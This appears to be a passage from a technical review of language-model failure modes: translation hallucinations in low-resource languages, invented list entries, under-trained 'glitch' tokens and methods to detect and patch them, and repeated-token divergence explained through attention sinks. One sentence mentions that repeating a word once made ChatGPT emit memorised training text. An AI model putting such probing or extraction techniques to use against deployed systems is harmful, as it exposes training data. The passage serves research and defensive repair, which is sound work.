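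Under the scoring rule from the first section, if between a fifth and a third of translations are usable, translating beats abstaining only when the harm from a bad translation is less than about a quarter to a half of the benefit from a good one. Medical advice rarely meets that condition. Claude's caution was therefore reasonable if its translations would have been about as bad as Gemini's. Whether they would have been is unknown, because the researchers treated Dinka as a language that Claude does not support and did not score the remaining 38 percent.

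The errors could be dangerous. Gemini turned a Dinka sentence about the "killing action" of antiseptic soap on germs into an instruction to kill people immediately. It changed a Fulfulde remark about ways to measure mortality into a claim that people were using tricks to inflate the death toll. In Dinka and Kanuri, the translations of whole sets of sentences from doctor-patient conversations were often entirely invented.

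Religious themes were common, as they had been in Google Translate in 2018. GPT-4o translated the Fulfulde for "since you have a fever" as "Prepare your mat, we are about to pray." When translating a Dinka sentence about drive-in virus tests, Gemini added that the people tested "were all remembered in prayer". Religious training text may again be the cause, but the researchers did not trace these sentences to a source.

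Other invented translations had no such theme. Given a Kanuri sentence meaning that extensions of surveillance must have an expiry date, GPT-5.4 wrote that people have ten fingers and ten toes, "and all of them are counted together". Gemini apparently recognised only the country's name in another Kanuri sentence, about face masks in Panama, and wrote about the Panama Papers and tax evasion. This resembles the pattern Xu and colleagues found in older systems, where a few source tokens influenced the whole output without guiding it word by word.

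Gemini's blank outputs are harder to interpret. It often returned nothing when translating into Dinka or Kanuri, but invented text when translating from them into English. Perhaps a model trained on little Dinka can't produce fluent Dinka text, but can still produce fluent English. Blank outputs can also be a technical fault. GPT-5.4-mini returned them when its reasoning mode used too many tokens, so the researchers turned reasoning off.

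OpenAI's content filters withheld 28 percent of GPT-5.4's translations from Dinka and 34 percent of GPT-5.4-mini's. These cases are closer to refusal than to abstention. The researchers could not tell whether the models had invented hateful text or the filters had misjudged harmless text.

The study listed no declined translations for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, although the older GPT-4o had declined some. GPT-5.4 nevertheless translated Dinka poorly. With the filtered sentences left out, it scored 9.35 BLEU from Dinka to English, and Google's guide to BLEU describes anything below 10 as "almost useless". The study counted a language as supported if a model usually produced some translation into or out of it. GPT-5.4-mini was therefore counted as supporting all 36 languages, while Claude was not credited with Dinka because it said it did not know the language.

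A model can also write in a better-known relative of the language it is asked for. When asked for Kurmanji, GPT-5.4 and Gemini both wrote Sorani Kurdish, which uses a different script. Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025), in *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting*, found that models often replaced words in Sylheti, which has about 11 million speakers, with standard Bangla. Readers who know only Bangla would probably miss this error. Adding a dictionary and grammar rules to the prompt improved the translations from all five models in the study.

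### From repetition to invention

Language models also run out of knowledge when they answer questions. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) studied this by asking models for more facts than exist. One prompt began a list of "25 colors" in the Olympic rings, which have only five. The main test used 95 such lists, none with more than 15 correct entries. The researchers labelled the first appearance of each entry as correct or hallucinated, and every later appearance as a repetition.

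Most of the evidence comes from Pythia, a family of eight models of different sizes trained on the same text. The smaller models gave a few answers and then repeated them. The larger ones repeated less and gave more correct answers, but they also invented more. The same shift occurred as the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained. After 2 to 4 billion tokens it mostly repeated itself, and later in training it gave more correct answers and more invented ones.

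In a harder test, the researchers replaced the subjects of the questions with made-up names, such as a manga artist called Haru Tanemura, so no entry could be right. The share of hallucinated entries rose from about 15 percent in Pythia models with under a billion parameters to over 30 percent in larger ones. None of the Pythia models abstained.

Part of that increase reflects a greater variety of false statements rather than a greater share of false entries. A model that invented one manga and repeated it 24 times would be counted as producing one hallucination and 24 repetitions, though all 25 entries would be false. The change still matters to users, who can spot a list that repeats one title but may believe a list of 25 different ones.

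Asking for 25 entries also pushed the models to keep going, but it did not cause the difference between larger and smaller models. When Ivgi and colleagues removed the number from the prompt, larger Pythia models still repeated fewer entries than smaller ones (an average of 9.7 compared with 16.4) and invented more (6.2 compared with 2.9).

Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, generally moved models in the same direction. Llama 3 70B was an exception. After instruction tuning, it listed fewer entries of every kind because it stopped early or changed the subject, but the share of hallucinations among the facts it gave stayed about the same.

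Simple remedies gave mixed results. Choosing tokens more randomly reduced repetition but produced more invented answers and fewer correct ones. Telling instruction-tuned models to list only facts they were sure of made nearly all of them hallucinate more. After seeing examples of lists that ended and gave way to a new topic, the base versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 often changed topic instead of inventing entries, but the examples had little effect on Pythia and OLMo.

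Within a single answer, models usually gave correct facts first, then invented ones, and finally repeated themselves. Even a large model can therefore fall into repetition if it writes for long enough.

Later work has supported parts of this account without repeating the experiment. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) takes the ordering as background for studying how repetition works inside models. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found a related change in 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. On tasks from addition to geography, early models often failed to answer. Larger models with more instruction tuning were right more often but also gave many more plausible wrong answers. Some of the early models' non-answers were irrelevant text, so those models had not necessarily recognised their limits.

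### Whether more training cures the problem

More training reduces the number of failures. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, tested five models in English, Danish, German and Icelandic. The smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, hallucinated in up to 60 percent of its answers and did worst in Icelandic. Larger models generally did better, but all five did worse in the lower-resource languages.

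Models from different families also differ in their training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) controlled the data completely by training models from scratch on facts in a fixed format of subject, relation and object, such as an album, "track" and a song title. They counted a generated object as a hallucination if it did not appear with the given subject and relation in the training data.

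With a fixed set of facts, larger models that trained for longer hallucinated less. On the smallest set, the best model had a hallucination rate of about 5 percent for facts it had seen. But no model got below 50 percent on unseen facts, because most of those facts, such as the names of songs, can't be worked out from others. Models had to train on the same facts 20 or more times to learn them well, and this repetition eventually made them worse on unseen facts. Adding facts to the training set raised the hallucination rate if the model stayed the same size, since it had more to memorise.

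Given these results, "more training" is too vague a remedy. A larger model can store more of its training data, and new data can fill particular gaps, but neither helps with a fact or language that is still missing from the data. A model needs to abstain on those inputs, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this.

The remaining failures can also be harder to catch. Hron and colleagues trained detectors to find their models' hallucinations, and the detectors did worse on the output of larger models. Part of that drop may come from the researchers' measure, the area under a precision-recall curve, which tends to be lower when there are fewer errors to find. In a study by Zhou and colleagues, people who checked models' answers often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they considered difficult.

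In long factual answers, Qwen3-32B was much more accurate than Qwen3-0.6B throughout, but its rate of false claims grew faster. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), which reports these measurements, draws the broader conclusion that bigger models are less reliable. At the start of the answer, 11 percent of the larger model's claims were false, compared with 63 percent of the smaller model's. By the end, the larger model's rate had grown by 153 percent, to about 28 percent, while the smaller model's had grown by 14 percent, to about 72 percent.

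Chakrabarti's evidence on detection is stronger. A standard method asks a model the same thing several times and flags the answers if they differ in meaning. The method's average score for the first false claim in a series fell from 0.37 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.26 for the 8-billion-parameter one, and its score for the false claims that directly followed fell from 0.26 to 0.17. The larger model made fewer false claims but repeated them more consistently, so the method gave them lower scores.

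Translation has changed in a similar way. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, report from the translation company Language Weaver that when older neural systems added text, it was often babble or repeated words. Some older output was fluent, though, such as the medical sentences in Müller's experiment. Language models can insert one or two plausible words into an otherwise good translation. In one case, the Dutch translation of an English sentence about "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" named North Korea, which the source did not mention.

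Vasileva and Sim looked for such additions in 197 Italian translations, of which 22 contained one. A program that searched for words without a counterpart in the source found 17 of the 22, but it also flagged 59 other translations, so only 22 percent of its flags were correct. The company's model for estimating translation quality raised no false alarms but found only 4 of the 22. Some added words help the reader. Translating "Al's was around the corner" into Italian requires adding the word "shop", and a program that only matches words cannot easily distinguish that addition from the invented reference to North Korea.

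## Tokens the model has hardly ever seen

A model can also lack training data for a single entry in its vocabulary, such as the user name "SolidGoldMagikarp". In early 2023, when researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat the name, it answered "distribute".

### How unused tokens enter a vocabulary

Most language models split text with byte-pair encoding. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, describe how the method builds a vocabulary from a collection of text:

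1. Split the text into bytes, the small units in which computers store characters. These are the first tokens.
2. Find the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often, and add the merged pair to the vocabulary as a new token.
3. Repeat until the vocabulary reaches the planned size.

The tokenizer, the program that splits text for the model, then applies the same merges in the same order to any new text. Merges stay within a word, but a token can include the space before the word, as " SolidGoldMagikarp" does.

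The method adds tokens based only on frequency, so one repetitive file can add several. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) gives examples from StarCoder2, a code model whose developers published the tokenizer's data. Several tokens came from one document that repeated a run-together "Lorem ipsum" to illustrate long variable names in Java. Swiss German tokens such as "Ostschwizertütsch" came from a file of answers to a Wordle game.

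Merging also leaves fragments in the vocabulary. In GPT-2's, the Reddit user name " TheNitromeFan" is token 42,090 and its fragment " TheNitrome" is token 42,089. Once the full name has its own token, the fragment's token is used only when someone writes " TheNitrome" without "Fan".

These tokens would do less harm if the model were later trained on the same text as the tokenizer, but often it isn't. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) suggested that GPT-2's tokenizer was built from text that included online shops' internal pages, game logs and Reddit threads, which were left out of the model's own training text. A commenter on *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation* linked several of the user names to a leaderboard for r/counting, a Reddit community that counts upwards one post at a time. The programmer Simon Willison reported in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that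 the user davidjl123 had made 163,477 posts there.

### What training does to an unused token

A model has an input vector for each token, which it looks up whenever the token appears in the text. It also has an output vector, w_i, for calculating how probable token i is as the next one. The token's score is w_i · h, where h is the model's internal state at that point. In the simplest form of training, each prediction changes the output vector as follows:

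w_i ← w_i − η (p_i − y_i) h

Here η is a small step size, p_i is the probability the model gave to token i, and y_i is 1 if that token came next and 0 otherwise. For a token that never occurs, y_i is always 0, so every step pushes its vector away from the current state. All unused tokens receive similar pushes, so Land and Bartolo expected the output vectors of these tokens to point in a similar direction, one that makes the tokens very improbable.

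The input vector gets no such signal, because it affects a prediction only when the token is in the text. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights slightly at each training step. If each step removes one part in 100,000, less than 1 percent of an unused vector is left after 500,000 steps. Without weight decay, the vector stays at its random starting value. Either way, it contains no information about the token.

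Some models, including GPT-2, use a single vector for both purposes. The pushes on the output side then also change what the model reads.

### The discovery of "SolidGoldMagikarp"

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found the tokens in early 2023 while working at SERI MATS, an AI safety research programme. They were sorting the token vectors of GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model with the same tokenizer, into clusters of related meaning. When they looked up the token nearest to the centre of each cluster, the same few odd strings kept appearing. These strings lay close to the average of all the token vectors. In GPT-J, " SolidGoldMagikarp" was 0.06 from that average, while the mean distance for all tokens was 1.00.

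In the largest version of GPT-2, however, the odd tokens were among the farthest from the average, while in the smallest they were close to it. A comment under the original post attributed GPT-2's strange geometry to its shared vectors, but both versions share them, so sharing alone can't explain the difference.

To find more such tokens, Rumbelow and Watkins asked a version of GPT-3, davinci-instruct-beta, to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. They then gave ChatGPT the few thousand tokens it had failed to repeat, in lists of 50. This left 374 tokens. They classed 241 of these as "merely confused", such as the fragment "bsite", which ChatGPT completed to "website", and the other 133 as "truly weird".

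The GPT-3 model sometimes replaced a weird token with another word, turning "DevOnline" into "dog". Asked to repeat " guiActiveUn", it answered "You are not a robot" or "You are a banana" about equally often, although it was set to choose the most probable token every time. Some replies resembled abstentions, such as "I can't hear you". These are poor evidence that the model had detected a problem, because for "StreamerBot" it alternated between "You're a jerk" and saying that it didn't know what the user was talking about.

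Some of the tokens had probably appeared in training a few times. When asked to repeat " TheNitromeFan", ChatGPT answered "182", which would make sense if the name had appeared in its training data mainly among the numbers on r/counting.

In a follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), Rumbelow and Watkins showed three models examples of copying and then gave them something new to copy. They tested 85 of the odd tokens, 100 English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits. The table shows how often each model succeeded.

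| Model | Odd tokens | English words | Nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT-2 XL | 51% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-J | 20% | 100% | 100% |

The models could copy gibberish far more reliably than these tokens. A nonsense string normally splits into short, common tokens, each with a well-trained vector. A user name with its own token is represented by a single vector that carries almost no information.

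OpenAI had apparently fixed ChatGPT by 14 February 2023, but the problem returned in other models. Willison reported that GPT-4 read " davidjl" as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". In January 2025 Willison's *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* described the token " Nameeee", which DeepSeek's models mistook for emoji or a mathematical expression. Instruction tuning does not necessarily remove the behavior, perhaps because the tuning text rarely contains these tokens either. *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models*, a post published by the research group EleutherAI, reported that tuned versions of GPT-3 responded to such tokens much as their base models did. The responses were similar enough to identify the base models of several tuned versions.

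### Finding the tokens from a model's weights

Asking a model to repeat its whole vocabulary is slow, so Land and Bartolo, who work at the AI company Cohere, used the vectors to narrow the search. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Remove tokens that are unsuitable for the test, such as those containing only part of a character and those that the tokenizer never produces from text.
2. Give every other token a score based on its vectors.
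3. Keep the most suspicious 2 percent.
4. Prompt the model to produce each of these candidates, and confirm those to which it gives a probability below 1 percent.

If the model has separate input and output vectors, the score is the length of the input vector, since weight decay leaves unused tokens with short ones. If it shares them, the method needs a set R of tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders that developers reserve for later. It averages their vectors and measures how far each token's direction is from that average:

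u = (1/|R|) Σ w_i, summed over the tokens in R

distance_i = 1 − (w_i · u) / (‖w_i‖ ‖u‖)

A distance of 0 means that the token's vector points in exactly the same direction as the average unused one.

The last step uses three prompts that make an ordinary token almost certain to appear. One shows a device that has copied the same string about twenty times, and another repeats the string without a break. In the third, an assistant says it knows of no specific meaning for "edslfkj" and is then asked about the candidate token, so its reply should begin by repeating that token. Land and Bartolo confirmed a token only if its highest probability across all three prompts was below 1 percent.

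They checked the shortcut on OLMo v1.7, a model with public training data. The scores correlated closely with how often each token occurred in that data. When they ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens, 191 failed, and 175 of those were among the 993 candidates they had selected with the shortcut. The table shows their results for nine models.

| Model | Vocabulary | Candidates tested | Confirmed |
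|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 993 | 178 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 |

The first four rows support the explanation based on mismatched data. GPT-NeoX's developers built its tokenizer from the model's own training dataset, and only 10 tokens failed. OLMo uses the same tokenizer with different training data, and 178 failed. GPT-J also uses another model's tokenizer, GPT-2's, and has three times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-2 XL. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is one of GPT-J's confirmed tokens, but GPT-2 passed the test on it.

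The vocabulary alone doesn't determine the number, since the two Gemma models share a vocabulary but their numbers differ by a factor of four. The 2 percent limit probably also excludes some cases just beyond it, since 83 percent of the candidates in Qwen1.5 32B failed.

The prompts test whether a model can write a token, but a model may read some tokens correctly and never write them, such as special tokens that appear only in inputs during training. The scores have a weakness too, because the length of the input vector is informative only if the model was trained with suitable weight decay and starting values.

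To test models with private weights, Land and Bartolo took candidate tokens from related tokenizers and asked the models to reformat a list of these "passwords" without changing them. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o got many of the strings wrong and then could not tell their own wrong versions from the originals. Claude 2.1 also failed on some, but none of the candidates caused errors in Claude 3, which appears to use a new tokenizer.

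### Other searches and a wider definition

*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used a broader test, asking seven models to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters. A token counted as a glitch if a model failed any of these tasks. The three tokenizers had 182,517 tokens between them, and 7,895, or about 4 percent, were glitches. In one example, GPT-3's text-davinci-003 correctly answered a question about the game studio Nitrome. Deleting the space in "The Nitrome" turned the name into a single token, and the model then wrote about curry.

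Li and colleagues noticed that glitch tokens have vectors close to one another. Their program, GlitchHunter, links neighbouring tokens into a graph, divides the graph into clusters, and tests the clusters for glitch tokens. It used 73 percent fewer queries than an exhaustive search, with a precision of up to 99 percent. But its average recall was 63 percent, so it missed more than a third of the glitch tokens.

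Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, searched for uncertainty instead of a pattern in the vectors. Their program asks a model to repeat a token t and measures the entropy of its prediction:

H(t) = −Σ P(v) log P(v)

The sum runs over every token v that the model could write next. Entropy is near zero when one token has almost all the probability and high when many are about equally likely. Starting from one token, the program uses the slope of H to estimate the entropy of the 32 tokens with the nearest vectors. It tests the eight with the highest estimates and continues from the one with the highest measured entropy. On average over ten models, 612 of the first 1,000 tokens it selected were glitches, about a tenth more than the best earlier method found. It may miss tokens that a model misreads with confidence, as ChatGPT did when it consistently read " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute".

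Different definitions produce very different counts. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 tokens in Llama 3 8B, or 0.4 percent of its vocabulary. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) applied the three-task test to the closely related Llama 3.1 8B and counted 22,026, or 17 percent. About a quarter of these failed only the character-counting task, which is hard for a model that doesn't receive letters one by one. Many of the rest may be like "bsite", which is common enough in training but awkward in isolation.

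### Familiar text in unfamiliar pieces

A string can usually be split into tokens from a model's vocabulary in many ways. A tokenizer might always produce " cat" as one token, though the vocabulary also contains " ", "c" and "at". Zheng and colleagues tested how models handle splits that would not have appeared in training. They split the text of 20 benchmarks either at random or into single characters. The table shows how much of their normal performance three instruction-tuned models kept.

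| Model | Random pieces | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

This is an easier problem than an under-trained token because only the combination is new. Each piece has occurred often in training and has an informative vector, so the model can work out the word from its parts, whereas an under-trained token gives it no parts to work with. Unusual pieces can even help. Grouping digits in threes from the right instead of the left raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers from 36.5 to 70.2 percent.

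Models without instruction tuning did much worse at writing. When a request for a recipe was split into single characters, one model began its reply "I aam glade tio hear". But the base version of Llama 3.1 8B could repeat 91 percent of words split in unusual ways, about as many as the tuned version. Both versions performed close to chance at distinguishing correctly spelled words split in unusual ways from misspelled words.

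Zheng and colleagues concluded that both versions treat the text as full of spelling mistakes. The base model continues in the same style, while the tuned one has learned to answer fluently whatever the request looks like. When they tuned a small Llama model without the markers that separate a request from its answer, common English words made up 7 percent of its output, compared with 79 percent after normal tuning. Instruction tuning can therefore hide the effect of strange input, since the user sees a fluent answer whether or not the input is strange.

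### Repairing a finished model

If models can read familiar pieces in new combinations, a developer can replace a glitch token with such pieces without changing the model. The obvious way is to delete the merge that creates the token. Tang and colleagues tried this on Qwen3.8-27B and fixed 41 percent of its glitch tokens, but 6.5 percent of the normal tokens began to fail, and the total number of glitches rose. For example, the tokenizer needs the glitch token "rastructure" as a step towards building "Infrastructure".

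GlitchPatch leaves the merges alone and swaps the glitch token only after the tokenizer has finished. To choose a replacement, it lists the ways to build the same string from normal tokens and uses a quick estimate to select up to eight. A candidate must then pass one test each of repetition, spelling and length. Those that pass receive a score based on 12 further prompts:

U = N_fixed/12 − 2 · N_broken/m − 0.02 · (added tokens)/8

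N_fixed is the number of prompts that failed with the original token but succeed with the replacement, N_broken is the number that succeeded with the original but fail with the replacement, and m is the total number that succeeded with the original. Suppose 4 prompts succeeded with the original token, and a replacement fixes 6, breaks 1 and adds 2 tokens. Its score is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.005 = −0.005, below the required 0.05, so GlitchPatch rejects it. Without the broken prompt, the score would be 0.495. GlitchPatch keeps the original token unless the best candidate also passes four final prompts.

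Across ten models, this method repaired 85 percent of glitch tokens on average and reduced their share of the vocabulary from 14.9 to 2.3 percent. The best competing method, which adds a small trained component to the model, repaired 71 percent. Choosing the pieces individually made a large difference, since splitting each glitch token into characters repaired only 48 to 54 percent in three of the models, even with no limit on added tokens.

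Building the list of replacements took between 0.4 and 2.1 hours on eight A100 processors, and using it slowed the models by less than 0.1 percent on average. A developer has to rebuild the list whenever the model's weights or tokenizer change. In Qwen3.8-27B, 5 percent of the glitch tokens could not be replaced because they were already single bytes or other short units.

No normal token stopped working, because the method never replaces normal tokens. The repair rate is generous, since the final test uses reworded versions of the three tasks used to choose the replacements. Tang and colleagues therefore sampled 2,000 glitch tokens in each of five models and tested them on answering questions about named things, copying text exactly and completing names in program code. Average accuracy rose from 45 to 68 percent, so the repaired models still failed about a third of the time.

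## What happens when one word is repeated many times

A word such as "poem" has a well-trained token, but a long run of it is unlike ordinary text. When a user gives a language model such a run, or asks for one, the model may repeat the word for a while and then drift into unrelated text. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) call this repeated-token divergence in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*. In one of their examples, LLaMA-1 went from "poem" to the industrial growth of the United States in the 19th century, and then kept repeating sentences about that. The same behavior once led ChatGPT to output passages it had memorised from its training text.

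Google Translate's 2018 prophecies also began with a repeated word, but they came from a decoder whose separate source text gave it nothing useful to translate. In a chat model, the prompt and the reply form a single sequence. A familiar word repeated many times makes an unfamiliar sequence, but its perplexity is still low because another "poem" is easy to predict after the first few.

### Attention sinks

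A Transformer language model processes text in layers, and in each layer it combines information from different tokens. For the token at position i, it compares a query vector q_i with a key vector k_j for every token up to and including i. It turns the results into weights and averages the tokens' value vectors v_j:

α_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ exp(q_i · k_m / √d), summed over m ≤ i

o_i = Σ α_ij v_j, summed over j ≤ i

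Here d is the number of entries in each key vector. Every layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads. A small network of neurons then processes each token's result separately.

The weights α_ij add up to 1, so a head has to distribute all of its attention even if no earlier token is useful. Much of it often goes to the first token, whatever that token is, and researchers call this an attention sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang et al., 2024) found that the first token has a small value vector, so it takes up attention but adds little to the average. Models of up to a billion parameters developed no sinks when their attention weights did not have to add up to 1. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) argues that sinks are useful because they keep a model from mixing too much information between tokens.

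The first token has a small value vector, but its main internal vector becomes much longer than those of other tokens. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama 2 7B, the length of this vector and the attention the token receives both jump at around the second layer.

Gu and colleagues measured how the input affects the sink, using sequences of 64 tokens. They counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30 percent of its attention on average. The table shows the share of heads with a sink.

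| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77% | 70% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 92% | 90% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99% | 91% | 0% |

Repeating one token removed the attention sink at the first token in three of the four models, because every copy became a sink and attention spread among them. Random tokens left most of the sinks in place, so this mechanism can't explain how models respond to gibberish in general.

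### Why every copy looks like the first token

Suppose that a prompt consists only of the word "dog", and that each copy starts with the same value vector v. The first copy has nothing else to average, so attention returns v. The third copy might give the three copies weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, but the result is the same:

0.2v + 0.3v + 0.5v = v

If every copy of a word has the same vector v, attention's weighted average of forty copies is v, whatever the weights. A single copy also gives v, so the average contains no information about how many copies there were. The neurons then process identical vectors and pass identical results to the next layer. Gu and colleagues prove that all the copies therefore have the same internal state in every layer, and each copy's vector has the unusually large magnitude of a first token's.

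The proof covers models that have no position information and models that use any of three common methods of representing position, including the rotary scheme in Llama. These methods change the attention weights but not the vectors being averaged. GPT-2 is an exception because it adds a learned position vector to each token before the first layer, so the copies differ. When Gu and colleagues swapped GPT-2 XL's first and fifth position vectors, the attention sink moved to the fifth token.

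Real prompts usually begin with a special start token and an instruction, so the repeated word is not alone. Yona and colleagues prove that this makes less and less difference as the run grows. If k other tokens come before n copies of a word, the result of attention for the last copy differs from the result for the word on its own by at most

2 r k e^δ / n

Here r is the length of the longest value vector, and δ is a constant that limits how unevenly the model can distribute attention. Doubling the number of copies halves the bound. They also prove that the convergence holds in all later layers. When they gave Llama 2 a short prefix followed by 500 copies of "cat", "dog", "the" or "bla", the output of the first attention layer came close to its output for a single copy of the word.

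They also traced how Llama 2 creates a sink:

1. In the first layer, heads tend to give attention to any token except the current one. The first token has no alternative and can only use itself, which produces a result clearly different from that of other tokens. This acts as a mark.
2. In the next layer, the mark activates two "sink neurons", which add very large values to the token's vector.
3. In later layers, the token with this large vector attracts attention.

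The first step detects a token that is alone, but a long run of identical tokens gives almost the same result, so the copies receive the mark too. As Yona and colleagues added repetitions, the copies' vectors grew until they were about as long as the start token's. Creating a sink took about 450 repetitions in LLaMA-1, 1,000 in Llama 2, 1,200 in Mistral and 4,000 in Llama 3.

To test whether the neurons were responsible, Yona and colleagues set the neurons' output to zero. The vectors became much shorter for both the start token and the repeated words, and the same happened in the other three models. This is good evidence that the neurons produce the large vectors, but weaker evidence that they cause the unrelated text, because the experiment did not measure what the models wrote. Some words, such as "dust", created no sink in Llama 2 however often they appeared in the test, and the researchers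 do not know why.

The behavior of the first layer was specific to Llama 2, but a newer experiment supports the general explanation. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) forced the 16th token of ordinary text to attend only to itself. In Llama 3.2 3B, the share of heads with a sink at that token rose from 0.1 to 74 percent. It rose in all five models they tested, though only from 4 to 15 percent in Mistral. Changing the position information in the first token's key made little difference.

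Kiya and colleagues then tried sequences of 64 tokens with no start token. In Llama 3.2 3B, a sequence of identical tokens produced very large values at every position. When they put a different token second or third, the large values appeared before it but subsided afterwards. The pattern was clear in three models and weaker in Mistral and Pythia. This may explain why Yona and colleagues needed hundreds or thousands of repetitions, since their prompts began with other tokens whose influence fades gradually.

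### A correction and its cost

Yona and colleagues propose a correction that lets only the first token become a sink. While the model reads the prompt, the correction records the sink neuron's normally low activity at the second token. It uses that value for every later token, including those the model generates. The table shows how this changed accuracy on five standard tests, in percentage points.

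| Test | LLaMA-1 7B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
| WinoGrande | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| ARC | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

The paper calls these changes negligible. That is reasonable for Llama 2, but Mistral did worse on all five tests, by an average of 0.7 points, and the results have no margins of error. The benefit is also uncertain, because the paper gives examples of it but no success rate over many prompts.

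Rejecting prompts with long repetitions would be a simpler defense, but it would miss some combinations of different words that Yona and colleagues found activate the same neurons. Their correction acts on those neurons directly, but it does not make a model abstain or ask what the user wants. At best, the model keeps repeating the word, which is useful only to someone who asked for that.

### Losing count

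The correction also leaves the averaging problem in place. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compared a sequence with a copy that repeats its last token once more. They proved that the model's final vectors for the two sequences become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, which they call representational collapse. The model predicts the next token from this final vector, so once the sequences are long enough, it has to respond to both in the same way.

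In a simple example, an instruction has the vector (0, 1), each "dog" has the vector (1, 0), and every token has equal weight. With nine dogs after the instruction, the average is (0.9, 0.1), and a tenth dog changes each number by about 0.009. With 99 dogs, the average is (0.99, 0.01), and one more changes each number by only about 0.0001. Models often store numbers with two or three significant digits, so they can lose such a small difference.

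The proof assumes that information about position fades to nothing with distance, which may not be true of every model. But for a single repeated word, the theorem by Yona and colleagues gives the same conclusion without that assumption. If the results for n copies and n + 1 copies both approach the result for one copy, they must also approach each other.

The effect appears in inputs of ordinary length. In Gemma 7B, adding another 1 to a row of about 50 changed the resulting vector by an amount close to the limit of the model's numerical precision. Rows of varied digits had to be longer before their vectors became indistinguishable. Putting a comma after every third digit kept the vectors distinct, much as a different token interrupted the large values in the experiment by Kiya and colleagues.

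Barbero and colleagues also tested Gemini 1.5 on rows of ones that ended in a zero. When they asked for the last digit, the model began to answer "one" once the row reached about 300 digits. It found a zero more easily at the beginning of the row. When they asked it to add up a long row of ones, it most often answered 100, which suggests that it was guessing a common round number. A hint that the last digit was not necessarily a 1 improved its answers considerably, so the model could probably still detect the zero, and collapse can't be the whole explanation.

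Collapse explains why a model loses count, but not why it starts writing about something else. The sinks explain that change of topic better, because they disrupt attention throughout the later layers. Neither explains why the model changes to one topic rather than another.

### When a few copies are too many

Repetition can also affect predictions in much shorter prompts. *When More Becomes Less* (Wang, August 2026) tested 13 open models with up to 14 billion parameters on between 182 and 258 English nouns each. The prompts began with up to 30 copies of a noun. In one version, the model predicted the word right after the copies. In the other, it predicted the ending of a new sentence that followed them, such as "The word I keep thinking about is".

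Directly after the copies, the noun's probability rose with each repetition and levelled off at about 20 copies. Wang checked this in three models. After a new sentence, the probability usually rose and then fell. The table gives four of the 13 results. The last column shows each noun's probability at 30 copies compared with its own highest value, averaged over the nouns.

| Model | Copies at the peak | Probability at the peak | Probability at 30 copies | Average drop |
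|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3 | 22.3% | 6.5% | 73% |
| ModernBERT base | 3 | 66.8% | 37.2% | 52% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 10 | 5.8% | 4.2% | 43% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 30 | 10.1% | 10.1% | 14% |

Wang emphasises that the average drop was above zero in all 13 models, and in all 42 combinations of model, language and sentence in a further test with Spanish, Chinese, German and French. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the drop is measured from the highest value to the value at 30 copies. It can't be negative, and any irregularity in a curve makes it positive. SmolLM2 1.7B has a drop of 14 percent even though its average probability never fell.

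The average curves, which are more informative, peaked before 30 copies in 12 of the 13 models and in 30 of the 42 combinations. Wang also compared 3 copies with 30 in four models. The probability was clearly higher with 3 copies in two models, not clearly different in a third, and lower in OLMo 2 7B, which peaked at 10 copies.

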